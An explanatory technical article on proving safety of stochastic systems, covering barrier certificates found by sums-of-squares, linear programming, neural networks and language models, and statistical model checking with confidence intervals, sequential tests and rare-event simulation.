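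For the charger, the second part is a non-negative function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount whenever the robot is away from the charger, and may rise by a limited amount when the robot is there. The robot can't stay away forever, because the function would eventually have to fall below zero. More complicated requirements may need several such functions. To get an upper bound on the probability, one certifies a lower bound for the opposite requirement.

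Abate and colleagues also prove that a suitable region always exists. In a finite system, some region gives the exact probability, and in an infinite one, some region gives a bound as close to it as desired. They illustrate this with a gambler who wins £1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses £1 in each round, and stops only when ruined. Starting from £10, the probability of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.6703. A gambler whose fortune stays below some limit forever is certain to be ruined, so the probability of staying below the limit is a lower bound on the probability of ruin. A limit of £50 gives 0.62, £100 gives 0.66 and £200 gives 0.6702. No finite limit gives the exact value, because a gambler can pass the limit and still lose everything later.

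They also wrote a program that searches for such certificates automatically. In one test, the same gambler starts with £50 and must reach £100 before falling below £10. The true probability is about 0.83, and the bounds tighten as the degree of the polynomials increases:

| Degree | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.610 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 0.776 | 0.908 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.880 |

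The program used polynomials of degree 5 to prove a lower bound of only 0.621 on the probability of ruin from £10. For the upper bound, it searched exponential functions, which match the form of the exact answer, and found 0.671.

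## How are barrier certificates found?

Guessing x² or x⁴ and checking the inequality by hand was enough for the cart. Most systems need a program to find the function and then prove the inequality for every state, and the proof is often the harder part. Programs search among polynomials, step functions and neural networks, and researchers have recently begun to use language models to generate candidates.

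### Sums of squares

The standard method for systems described by polynomials has four steps:

1. Choose a template, such as B(x) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + b₃x³ + b₄x⁴. The coefficients and the allowance c are the unknowns.
2. Write each condition in the form "this polynomial is non-negative on this set".
3. Replace "non-negative" with "a sum of squares of polynomials", which is stronger but easier to check.
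4. Let a solver find the coefficients that give the smallest bound, B(start) + cT.

For the cart, which moves from x to 0.5x + w and fails when x² − 1 ≥ 0, step 2 gives three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- B(x) − 1 ≥ 0 wherever x² − 1 ≥ 0
- B(x) + c − E[B(0.5x + w)] ≥ 0 wherever 1 − x² ≥ 0

The third expression is a polynomial in x because the average of each power of w is a known number, such as 0.0025 for w². (If nobody knows the noise distribution, the search has to rely on data.)

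The second and third conditions apply only on part of the line, so proving them requires a multiplier. To prove that q ≥ 0 wherever h ≥ 0, the solver looks for a multiplier λ such that λ and q − λh are both sums of squares. Then q is at least λh everywhere, and λh is non-negative wherever h ≥ 0, so q is non-negative there too.

The function B(x) = x⁴ passes all three tests. It is the square of x². For the second condition, the multiplier λ = x² + 1 works, because x⁴ − 1 − (x² + 1)(x² − 1) = 0. For the third, with c = 0.0000225,

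B(x) + c − E[B(0.5x + w)] = 0.9375(x² − 0.002)².

This is a single square, so the condition holds for every x without a multiplier.

A solver finds such squares by searching for a matrix. For a polynomial of degree 4 in x, list the powers up to half that degree, m = (1, x, x²). The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀWm for some symmetric matrix W that is positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀWv is never negative for any vector v. In the example,

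```
W = [  0.00000375   0   -0.001875 ]
    [  0            0    0        ]
    [ -0.001875     0    0.9375   ]
```

Each coefficient of mᵀWm is a sum of entries of W, so matching the coefficients to those of the required polynomial gives linear equations. The problem is then a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and the requirement that certain matrices be positive semidefinite. Such programs are convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

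The problem stops being convex if two unknowns multiply each other. This happens when the program has to find a controller as well as B, or when the condition multiplies B by an unknown growth factor r. Users of that condition therefore choose r in advance. Ren and Zhao (2026) note in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* that the non-convex problem is NP-hard. The usual workaround is to fix one of the factors, but this can exclude valid certificates.

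Step 3 can also exclude some barrier certificates, because some non-negative polynomials in two or more variables are not sums of squares. A well-known example is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. A true inequality may therefore have no proof of this form.

Abate and colleagues use a different solver to find their certificates for infinite runs. They turn the polynomial conditions into a satisfiability problem over the real numbers, so their program can search for a polynomial certificate and a polynomial controller together.

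### The size of the matrix

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n state variables, m contains every product of the variables up to degree d. There are (n+d choose d) of these products, and W has one row for each.

| State variables | Degree | Rows in W | Distinct entries in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 21 |
| 10 | 4 | 66 | 2,211 |
| 10 | 8 | 1,001 | 501,501 |
| 100 | 4 | 5,151 | 13,268,976 |

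The table lists the degree of the polynomial that must be non-negative. This degree can be much higher than that of B. If the system's equation is cubic and B has degree 4, the average next value of B can have degree 12. With ten state variables, W then has 8,008 rows.

Mazouz and colleagues compared one polynomial with a series of polynomials on systems with up to four dimensions. One four-dimensional system was a car with a position, a heading and a speed. A single polynomial of degree 4 took about a minute and gave no useful bound on the probability of failing within 10 steps. A polynomial of degree 6 took 12 minutes and gave a bound of 0.88. Using a separate quadratic for each step also took 12 minutes, but gave a bound of 0.15.

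### Why the answer needs an exact check

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the matrix they return satisfies the equations only approximately and may not be positive semidefinite. Minimising the bound makes this worse, because it pushes the solution to the edge of what the conditions allow. For B(x) = x⁴, the smallest valid allowance is exactly 0.0000225. If a solver returned 0.0000224999, the inequality would fail near x² = 0.002 and the theorem would no longer apply.

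Raising c slightly, to 0.000023, fixes this by leaving room for rounding. It increases the bound for 10 steps only from 0.000225 to 0.00023. A program can then round the numbers to fractions, adjust W so that the coefficients match exactly, and confirm in exact arithmetic that W is positive semidefinite. As with the tables for finite models, this check doesn't rely on the solver.

Published certificates don't always pass strict checks. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) reran a method that trains polynomial certificates and checks them with sums of squares. By its own standard, the method accepted seven stability certificates for systems without noise, but four of them failed when Cao and colleagues tested the exact conditions.

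Another way to check a finished certificate is to use a satisfiability solver to look for a state that violates the inequality. If the solver proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. This check can take far longer than finding the certificate. Oumer and colleagues mention a case in which finding the certificate took about two minutes and the solver z3 had not finished checking it after six hours.

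### Step functions and linear programming

Low-degree polynomials change gradually, so they fit badly when the unsafe set has corners or the safe region has holes. In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024), Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues use a step function instead. They divide the safe region into cells and give B a constant value bᵢ on each cell i and the value 1 on the unsafe set.

The average next value of B then depends only on the probability of landing in each cell. This probability varies with the exact starting position inside cell i, so the method computes a lower and an upper limit for it. The condition for cell i is

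Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · bⱼ + pᵢᵤ ≤ bᵢ + c,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from cell i to cell j and pᵢᵤ is the probability of moving to the unsafe set. It must hold for every choice of probabilities that lies within the limits and sums to 1.

For the cart, even two cells give a good bound. Let the inner cell be |x| ≤ 0.5 and the outer cell be the rest of the track:

- From the inner cell, the cart reaches the outer cell with probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷, since the noise must exceed five standard deviations. It fails with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.
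- From the outer cell, it stays there with probability at most about ½ and fails with probability below 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

One choice of B is 0 on the inner cell and 2 × 10⁻²³ on the outer one. From the outer cell, the average next value of B is at most 1.8 × 10⁻²³, so B doesn't rise on average there. From the inner cell, it rises by less than 7 × 10⁻³⁰ per step on average. Starting from the middle, the probability of failing within 10 steps is therefore below 7 × 10⁻²⁹, whereas using x² as B gave a bound of 0.025.

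With more cells, a program has to choose the values. Finding the worst case over all the allowed probabilities is itself a linear program, and duality (a standard result about linear programs) turns this inner maximum into a minimum with the same value. The whole problem then becomes a single linear program, which gives the best step function for the chosen cells and limits. Mazouz and colleagues also give two methods that scale better. One alternates between two smaller linear programs and can need a lot of memory. The other uses gradient descent, and it is hard to decide when to stop it.

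In a test on a two-dimensional version of the cart whose safe region is not convex, a polynomial of degree 30 gave an upper bound of 0.925 on the probability of failure over 10 steps, after 197 seconds. A neural network gave a bound of 0.07 after an hour, and the step function gave the same bound after 69 seconds.

They report results for systems of up to eight dimensions, but the grid has to be coarse at that size. A grid with ten cells per dimension has 100 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in eight.

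Step functions also make it easier to find a controller. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that a single linear program can find the barrier and a safe controller together, with no loss from using duality.

*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that finds barrier certificates in the form of polynomials or step functions. The software assumes that each time step adds normally distributed noise. If the system's equation is not a polynomial, the user can supply linear upper and lower limits on it for each cell. The software was compared with two earlier tools, which use only sums of squares, on more than 30 problems with one to six dimensions. It handled systems with twice as many dimensions as its closest competitor, and in some cases it raised the proven probability of safety from 0 to 1.0.

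### Neural certificates

A neural network can represent much more complicated functions than a low-degree polynomial, but it is harder to prove that a network satisfies the required inequality. In 2023, Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić described a general approach in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*. A learner trains a network V to satisfy the certificate's conditions at sampled states. A verifier then checks the whole state space. If it finds states where the conditions fail, it adds them to the training data and the learner retrains the network. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation or time runs out.

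*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses the loop for reach-avoid requirements over an unbounded horizon. Its V is a rescaled version of the reach-avoid certificate in the previous section. V is positive, with a value of at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe set, where ρ is the required probability of success. Its average must fall by at least a fixed amount in each step until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ).

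The last condition is the hardest to check. It involves the average of V over all possible noise, which has no simple formula when V is a neural network, and it must hold at infinitely many states. The verifier handles these two problems separately.

At each grid point, the method divides the possible noise values into cells. For each cell, it computes an upper bound on V at the next state by passing a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. It then multiplies each bound by the probability of its cell and adds the results. Suppose three noise cells have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and V is at most 2, 3 and 5 on them. The average value of V at the next state is then at most 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 3.25. The noise must be bounded for this step, because finitely many bounded cells can't cover an unbounded range.

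To cover the states between grid points, the verifier uses a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the average next value can change per unit of distance. If every state in a grid cell is within distance τ of its grid point, the average next value anywhere in that cell is at most 3.25 + τK. With K = 20 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 3.45. If V is at least 3.6 throughout the cell, the condition holds there. With τ = 0.1, the bound would be 5.25, and the verifier would need a finer grid. Halving the spacing doubles the number of grid points in one dimension and multiplies it by 16 in four dimensions.

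Small failure probabilities make K large. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to climb from at most 1 at the start to at least a million on the unsafe set, so it must be very steep somewhere. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8. The condition on the average becomes

log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε

for some fixed ε > 0, where V now stands for the network's output. The error between grid points then multiplies the average by at most e^(τK), instead of adding an amount that depends on the steepest part of the original function. In one of their examples, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

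They also compute smaller Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the limits for the separate layers, which ignores that some neurons matter less than others. For a small example network, this gives 10, while their combination of techniques gives 4. On the networks in their experiments, the computation took 0.2 seconds, while a competing algorithm usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better value.

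The verifier refines the grid only where a check fails and a finer grid might help. If the condition fails at the grid point itself, refinement can't help, so the verifier returns the point to the learner. The learner also adjusts the policy during the loop, so the final proof applies to the adjusted policy and may not apply to the one the user supplied.

On four two-dimensional problems, the method proved a success probability of 99.9999 percent in about 40 to 175 seconds on average. Without the two improvements, the same program could prove only 80 percent for the pendulum, and took 12 minutes. On two three-dimensional systems, the improved method took about five to nine minutes, but it reached only 99.99 percent for one of them. In four dimensions, 5 of 10 runs proved 99.99 percent within 90 minutes.

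The table below collects some of the results for systems with noise. The problems and computers differ, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Method | System | Dimensions | Horizon | Failure bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 30 | linear, non-convex safe region | 2 | 10 steps | 0.925 | 197 s |
| Step function | same | 2 | 10 steps | 0.07 | 69 s |
| One quadratic per step | car | 4 | 10 steps | 0.15 | 721 s |
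| Logarithmic network | pendulum | 2 | unbounded | 0.000001 | 137 s |
| Logarithmic network | triple integrator | 3 | unbounded | 0.000001 | 454 s |
| Logarithmic network | planar robot | 3 | unbounded | 0.0001 | 400 s |

For the networks, "failure" includes never reaching the goal.

Reinforcement learning may already produce part of a certificate, because it computes a value function, which gives the expected total discounted reward from each state. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at its dock, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value is 10 at the dock, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, a function that falls with every step towards the dock. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitable rewards turn the value function into a certificate in this way, including for continuous states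 and for requirements on infinite runs. The result covers only policies that meet the requirement with probability 1, so it doesn't produce bounds such as 0.01 on the probability of failure. The experiments used a grid world small enough to compute the values by solving equations. A value function learned from samples would contain errors, so a verifier would still have to check it.

### Candidates from language models

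A certificate can come from any source if a reliable program checks it, so a language model can propose one even though its reasoning may be wrong. The three studies below concern systems without noise, where a certificate proves that the system never fails.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 such systems with one to eight dimensions, 68 of which also need a controller. Its program gives the language model a similar solved problem, if it has one, and asks for a candidate. It tests the candidate at 5,000 sampled states and, if the candidate passes, sends it to a satisfiability solver. If the solver rejects the candidate, the model receives the violated condition and a state where it fails, and tries again. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems with a single prompt and 90 with the full loop, while GPT-4o solved 17 and 46.

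Some of these proofs are weaker than they appear, because the program can replace functions such as sine with polynomial approximations that the solver can handle. Cao and colleagues use a stricter standard for their new collection of 105 safety and stability problems, accepting a certificate only if a solver or the proof assistant Lean proves every condition exactly as stated. A language model proposes the certificate, and when the solvers fail, an agent writes a Lean proof and repairs it using the error messages.

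In one example, the model proposed a controller and the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂² for a system whose equations include a cosine. The solvers proved three of the four conditions but timed out on the fourth, which contained the cosine. Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof.

Their full program solved 81 of the 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt at a certificate. It also solved 8 of the 10 problems that Taheri and colleagues had left unsolved. It solved 40 of the 51 problems that at least one of five existing tools could accept as input. Together, those tools produced certificates for 19 of the 51, and 11 of those certificates passed the strict check.

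The choice of checker mattered about as much as the feedback. The program solved 57 problems with only the satisfiability solvers and 60 with only Lean. The solvers could verify all 41 successful polynomial certificates, averaging under two seconds each. They verified only 18 of the other 40 successful certificates, while Lean verified 34 but averaged more than ten minutes each.

Ren and Zhao trained a language model to find barrier certificates. There was no large collection of solved examples, so they made their own by picking a random polynomial B and then building a system in which B never increases, which guarantees that B is a valid certificate. The trained model proposes a B for a new system, and a sum-of-squares solver checks it. Since B is now fixed, the products of unknowns disappear and the check is a convex problem. They report that this is several orders of magnitude faster than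 earlier numerical methods. But systems built around a known certificate may be easier than those engineers encounter, so success on similar systems would be weak evidence about real ones.

For a polynomial system with known noise, the check would use the average next value of B, which is still a polynomial, so the same solvers could do it. But a valid certificate could be useless, since it might prove only that the failure probability is below 0.99. Measuring success on systems with noise would therefore require counting how many certificates prove a required bound, as well as how many are valid.

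## What can simulation establish, and how many runs does it take?

The methods described so far need a table or formula that describes the system. Statistical model checking needs only a simulator and a fixed policy. But its answer comes from counting failures in random runs, so it always has some chance of being wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot always goes fast, and 11 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a fall. The estimate, 0.011, is very close to the true probability, which rounds to 0.0110. But another 1,000 trips could easily have produced 7 falls or 15, and someone who has only the simulator can't tell how close a batch's estimate is to the true value. A 95 percent confidence interval allows for this variation. It comes from a rule that turns the number of falls into a range. The rule's coverage is the share of repeated batches in which the range contains the true probability, and it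 must be at least 95 percent whatever that probability is.

### A sample size that does not depend on the system

Let p be the failure probability and p̂ the fraction of k independent runs that fail. Okamoto proved in 1959 that p̂ is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). Hoeffding later generalised the result, so the bound goes by both names. The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential function, which also gave the best barrier for the cart:

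1. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if not, subtract p from each score, and let S be the sum. Then p̂ ≥ p + ε exactly when S ≥ kε.
2. For any s > 0, this is the same as e^(sS) ≥ e^(skε). By Markov's inequality, the probability is at most E[e^(sS)] / e^(skε).
3. The runs are independent, so E[e^(sS)] is a product of k equal factors. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, each factor is at most e^(s²/8).
4. The bound is therefore e^(ks²/8 − skε). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2kε²).

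The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so the error is ε or more in either direction with probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). To keep this below δ, we need

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of ±0.01 at 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs.

The number of runs required does not depend on the number of states, so a model with four states needs as many runs as one with a trillion, although each run may take longer on the larger model. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the number of runs only to about 38,000, whereas narrowing the margin to ±0.001 at 95 percent confidence increases it to 1.84 million.

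Every run also has to end. The robot's trips end when it docks or falls, but some systems can cycle through states forever without failing. Over an unbounded horizon, the simulator has to detect when failure has become impossible. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that this requires storing the states a run has visited, which sacrifices the low memory use that makes simulation attractive.

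### Exact binomial intervals

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it does not use the fact that the number of failures here has a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson used this fact in 1934. The upper end of their 95 percent interval is the value of p at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and the lower end is the value at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability.

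For 11 falls in 1,000 trips, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.0055 to 0.0196. Its upper limit is just low enough to support the requirement that the robot fall with probability below 2 percent. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 runs is ±0.043, which gives an upper limit of 0.054, too high to support the requirement. Even in the worst case, when p is ½, Clopper–Pearson needs only 9,701 runs for ±0.01. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise tool developers to stop using the Okamoto bound for this purpose.

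The interval in most textbooks, named after Abraham Wald, assumes that p̂ is roughly normally distributed. This assumption works badly for small probabilities. The robot has about a one in three chance of completing 100 fast trips without falling, and the Wald interval is then the single value 0, which excludes the true probability. Its coverage is therefore at most 67 percent, whatever confidence level the user asked for.

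### Tools that missed their stated confidence level

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers. When the user fixed the number of runs, 5 of 8 tools used a method with proven coverage for probabilities, and three of those five used the inefficient Okamoto bound. When the user fixed the margin and the tool decided when to stop, only 2 of 10 tools used a method with proven coverage. PRISM's defaults were unsound in both settings. UPPAAL SMC used Clopper–Pearson correctly for a fixed number of runs, but for a fixed margin it recalculated the interval after every run, which invalidates the interval.

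They also measured the effect on 44 benchmark problems about expected rewards, repeating each analysis 5,000 times with a nominal coverage of 95 percent. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the normal interval's coverage was significantly below 95 percent on 10 problems, and the lowest was 90.8 percent. A common stopping rule, which builds a normal interval after each run and stops once it is narrow enough, had significantly low coverage on 16 problems. Its lowest coverage was 72.3 percent, meaning that more than a quarter of its intervals on that problem missed the true value.

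Expected rewards are harder to estimate than probabilities because a rare run can have a very large total. On a small chain built to show this, normal intervals computed from 500 runs contained the true expected reward about 39 percent of the time. If the total has a known maximum, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a valid interval, with a margin proportional to that maximum. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality instead, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of totals. Its interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

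When a quantity has no maximum, as with the length of the robot's trip, the method gives only a lower bound on the average. For 1,000 trips at 95 percent confidence, it replaces the longest 4.3 percent of the lengths with 0 and then takes the average. This bound approaches the true average as the number of runs grows. The Modest Toolset's simulator, modes, now uses these methods by default.

### Checking the results along the way

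The 95 percent guarantee covers one check at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose an engineer instead checks the interval after every run and stops as soon as it lies entirely below 2 percent. If the true failure probability is 2.1 percent, each check has only a small chance of passing the system by mistake, but the engineer makes thousands of checks. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the usual intervals, someone who keeps checking will, with probability 1, eventually see an interval that excludes the true value.

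One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, so that the shares add up to 5 percent. If the engineer checks every 1,000 runs and halves the share each time, the shares shrink so fast that Hoeffding's margin never falls below 0.0186, however long the simulation continues. Shares proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink slowly enough to let the margin keep falling toward zero.

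A better remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 95 percent. In one way of building it, a hypothetical gambler for each candidate value q starts with £1 and bets on the outcome of each run at odds that are fair if the failure probability is q. If q is the true value, Ville's inequality implies that the gambler ever reaches £20 with probability at most 1/20. After each run, the interval contains the values of q whose gamblers have not yet reached £20. The engineer can check the interval after every run and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that such intervals can be less than twice as wide as those for a number of runs fixed in advance.

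Someone who only needs a yes or no can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the basis of Younes and Simmons's method. The user chooses an indifference region around the threshold, for example from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, within which either verdict is acceptable. The test tracks the likelihood of the results so far if the failure probability is 2.5 percent, divided by their likelihood if it is 1.5 percent. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.025/0.015, about 1.67, and each success by 0.975/0.985, about 0.99. With error limits of 1 percent, the test rejects the system if the ratio reaches 100 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.01.

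A system that never fails passes after 452 runs. For the robot, the sequential test needs about 570 runs on average if the robot always goes slow and about 1,030 if it always goes fast. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 4,200. The sequential test takes longest when the true probability is inside the indifference region, because the ratio drifts slowly there.

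Many programs instead use Wald's approximate limits, (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α and β are the two permitted error rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that these limits guarantee only that the two error rates sum to at most α + β. The limits 1/α and β, used above, guarantee each rate separately, again by Ville's inequality. The difference is negligible for error rates of 1 percent. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, Wald's limits guarantee only that the individual rates are at most 0.222 and 0.125. *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) gives an example from Younes's thesis in which the simulated error rates were 0.175 and 0.082, both below these bounds.

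### The cost of rare failures

If a system fails with probability p, then k runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. To rule out a failure probability of p or more at 95 percent confidence, this must be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p runs without a single failure:

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| below 2 percent | 149 |
| below one in a million | about 3 million |
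| below one in a billion | about 3 billion |

At a thousandth of a second per run, 3 billion runs take about 35 days on one processor. The runs are easy to divide among many processors, but the total processor time stays the same.

To pass reliably, the system also has to be much safer than the claim. A system with a failure probability of one in ten million per run still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs, and so of not passing. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7 million runs. The engineer has to choose between the plans in advance, because adding runs after a failure gives the system a second chance to pass.

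Estimating a small probability p takes even more runs than bounding it. Estimating it to within 10 percent of its true value takes about 384/p runs, or 384 million if p is one in a million. No feasible number of ordinary runs could confirm the barrier bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴³ for the cart.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a cooling system has three independent pumps, each of which fails during a year with probability 0.001, and the system overheats if all three fail. The true probability of overheating is 10⁻⁹. If the simulator raises each pump's failure probability to 0.5, one run in eight overheats. This makes each overheating run (0.5/0.001)³ times too likely, so it counts as (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹ of a failure instead of 1. The average over all runs is still 10⁻⁹, but a margin of 10 percent takes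 about 2,700 runs instead of 384 billion.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the modeller misses a route to failure. Suppose a power cut, with probability 10⁻⁸, also stops all three pumps. The true probability of overheating is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If the simulator raises only the pumps' failure probabilities, the chance that 10,000 runs include a power cut is only one in ten thousand. Without one, the program reports about 10⁻⁹, which is eleven times too low, with a margin of roughly 5 percent. The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare run with a power cut gets an enormous weight. But the interval almost always misses the true probability, and adding runs only narrows it around the wrong value until there are enough runs to make a power cut likely.

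### Importance splitting

Importance splitting keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and starts new runs from the states of those that come closest to failing. Suppose a queue starts empty and overflows at 60 customers, and has a 10 percent chance of reaching each multiple of ten from the previous one before it empties. It then overflows before emptying with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The program starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach ten customers. It saves their states and starts 1,000 new runs from them, of which about 100 reach 20, and so on. Multiplying the six fractions gives an estimate with a relative standard error of about 23 percent after 6,000 short runs. The same number of ordinary runs would almost certainly produce no overflow.

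This version is called fixed effort because each stage has the same number of runs. Another version, RESTART, splits a run whenever it reaches a new level and removes the extra copies if they fall back below that level.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. If they are too far apart, no run reaches the next one and the estimate is 0. The measure of closeness to failure matters too. If most overflows begin with a jammed server, saving the runs with the longest queues may miss those in which the server has jammed.

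The usual intervals for both methods use normal approximations, so they lack the coverage guarantee of Clopper–Pearson intervals. Budde and colleagues list rare events as a future extension of their work on sound intervals, because the weights in some methods have no upper limit.

### Rare events in the QComp comparison

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on QComp 2023, a friendly competition that compared five tools on ten rare-event queries. The table gives some of the results after 30 minutes, with 95 percent intervals. DFTRES uses importance sampling, while FIG and modes use splitting.

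| Event | Reference value | DFTRES | FIG | modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queue overflows before it empties, within a time limit | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| same queue overflows at any point within the limit | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ ± 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| long-run overflow in a network of seven queues | about 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁵ | unsupported | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ ± 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ ± 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
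| molecule count reaches 50 in a yeast model | about 1.20 × 10⁻⁶ | unsupported | unsupported | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ ± 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

These results are impressive, since ordinary simulation could not reach such probabilities in half an hour. But in the second row, DFTRES's estimate is about a seventh of the true value, and its interval excludes that value by a wide margin. Its intervals after 1, 5 and 10 minutes were also too low. On the first query, which concerns the same queue, DFTRES was by far the most precise tool. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention its comparatively low performance on queues but don't give a cause. The cooling example also produces an estimate that is far too low, with a narrow interval, when the simulator neglects a route to failure.

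In the last row, the estimate from modes moved away from the reference value as the running time increased, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ after one minute to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ after thirty. The reference value is approximate, so the error could be in either the estimate or the reference.

Another of the five tools, RAGTIMER, builds part of the state space and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the probability. Its bound was 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for one chemical model, where the true probability is 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, but only 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸ for the yeast model.

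### Simulation needs a policy

On an MDP, many tools choose each action uniformly at random, often without notifying the user. For the robot, this gives a failure probability of 0.0085, below the worst case of 0.0110.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a robot starts in the first of 20 rooms, each with two doors. One door leads to the next room and the other to safety, and the robot fails if it gets through all 20 rooms. The worst policy always fails, but a policy that picks doors at random fails only about once in a million runs.

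Lightweight strategy sampling simulates many different policies instead. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2014) extended an early form of it from probabilities to rewards. Storing a policy as a table would take as much memory as the model, so the method represents each policy by a number, usually 32 bits long. When a run reaches a state with several actions, the program combines this number with the state, applies a hash function (which scrambles its input in a repeatable way), and uses the result to pick an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so it defines a memoryless policy.

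Testing many policies creates the same problem as checking many times, because the policy that looks worst may just have had unlucky runs. For 95 percent confidence across 1,000 policies, each interval can have only a 0.00005 chance of being wrong, which by Hoeffding's formula takes nearly three times as many runs per policy. Another precaution is to use one set of runs to pick out interesting policies and a fresh set to measure them.

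With these corrections, sampling can prove a requirement false. If one policy's interval lies entirely above 2 percent, the worst-case failure probability is also above 2 percent, with the stated confidence. But sampling can't rule out a worse policy among those it didn't try. In the example with 20 rooms, only one memoryless policy in about a million ever fails. A program that samples 10,000 policies misses it 99 percent of the time, and then every simulated run ends safely even though the worst-case failure probability is 1.

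D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, call this a fundamental limitation of sampling in constant memory. Overcoming it would require knowing how likely a random policy is to be among the best or worst, which is about as hard to find out as solving the original problem. A 32-bit number can also distinguish only about 4.3 billion policies, fewer than are possible with 33 states and two actions in each.

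One set of experiments used sampling to look for good trade-offs between several goals, such as a short trip and a low risk of falling. Each experiment sampled fewer than 10,000 policies. On a treasure-hunting model with 532,000 states, an exact model checker took 3.8 minutes, and sampling took 2 to 22 seconds. At their weakest point, the sampled trade-offs would have had to improve by a factor of 1.35 to 1.71 to match the exact ones. On a model with only 36,000 states, the factor was 10 to 32, so the number of states was a poor guide to how well sampling worked.

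### Bounds over every policy from samples

Simulation can give bounds over every policy if the program can recognise states and choose the actions itself. It then estimates the outcome probabilities of each action separately and computes the worst policy from these, as a model checker would, without having to run that policy as a whole. The robot's program would count how often "fast" leads to the edge, how often "slow" does, and how often the robot falls from there. In the example with 20 rooms, the program would choose the dangerous door each time.

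The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that, with a stated confidence, the reported value is within a chosen distance of the true worst case. The drawback is that the program must keep counts in memory for every action in every state it needs to consider.

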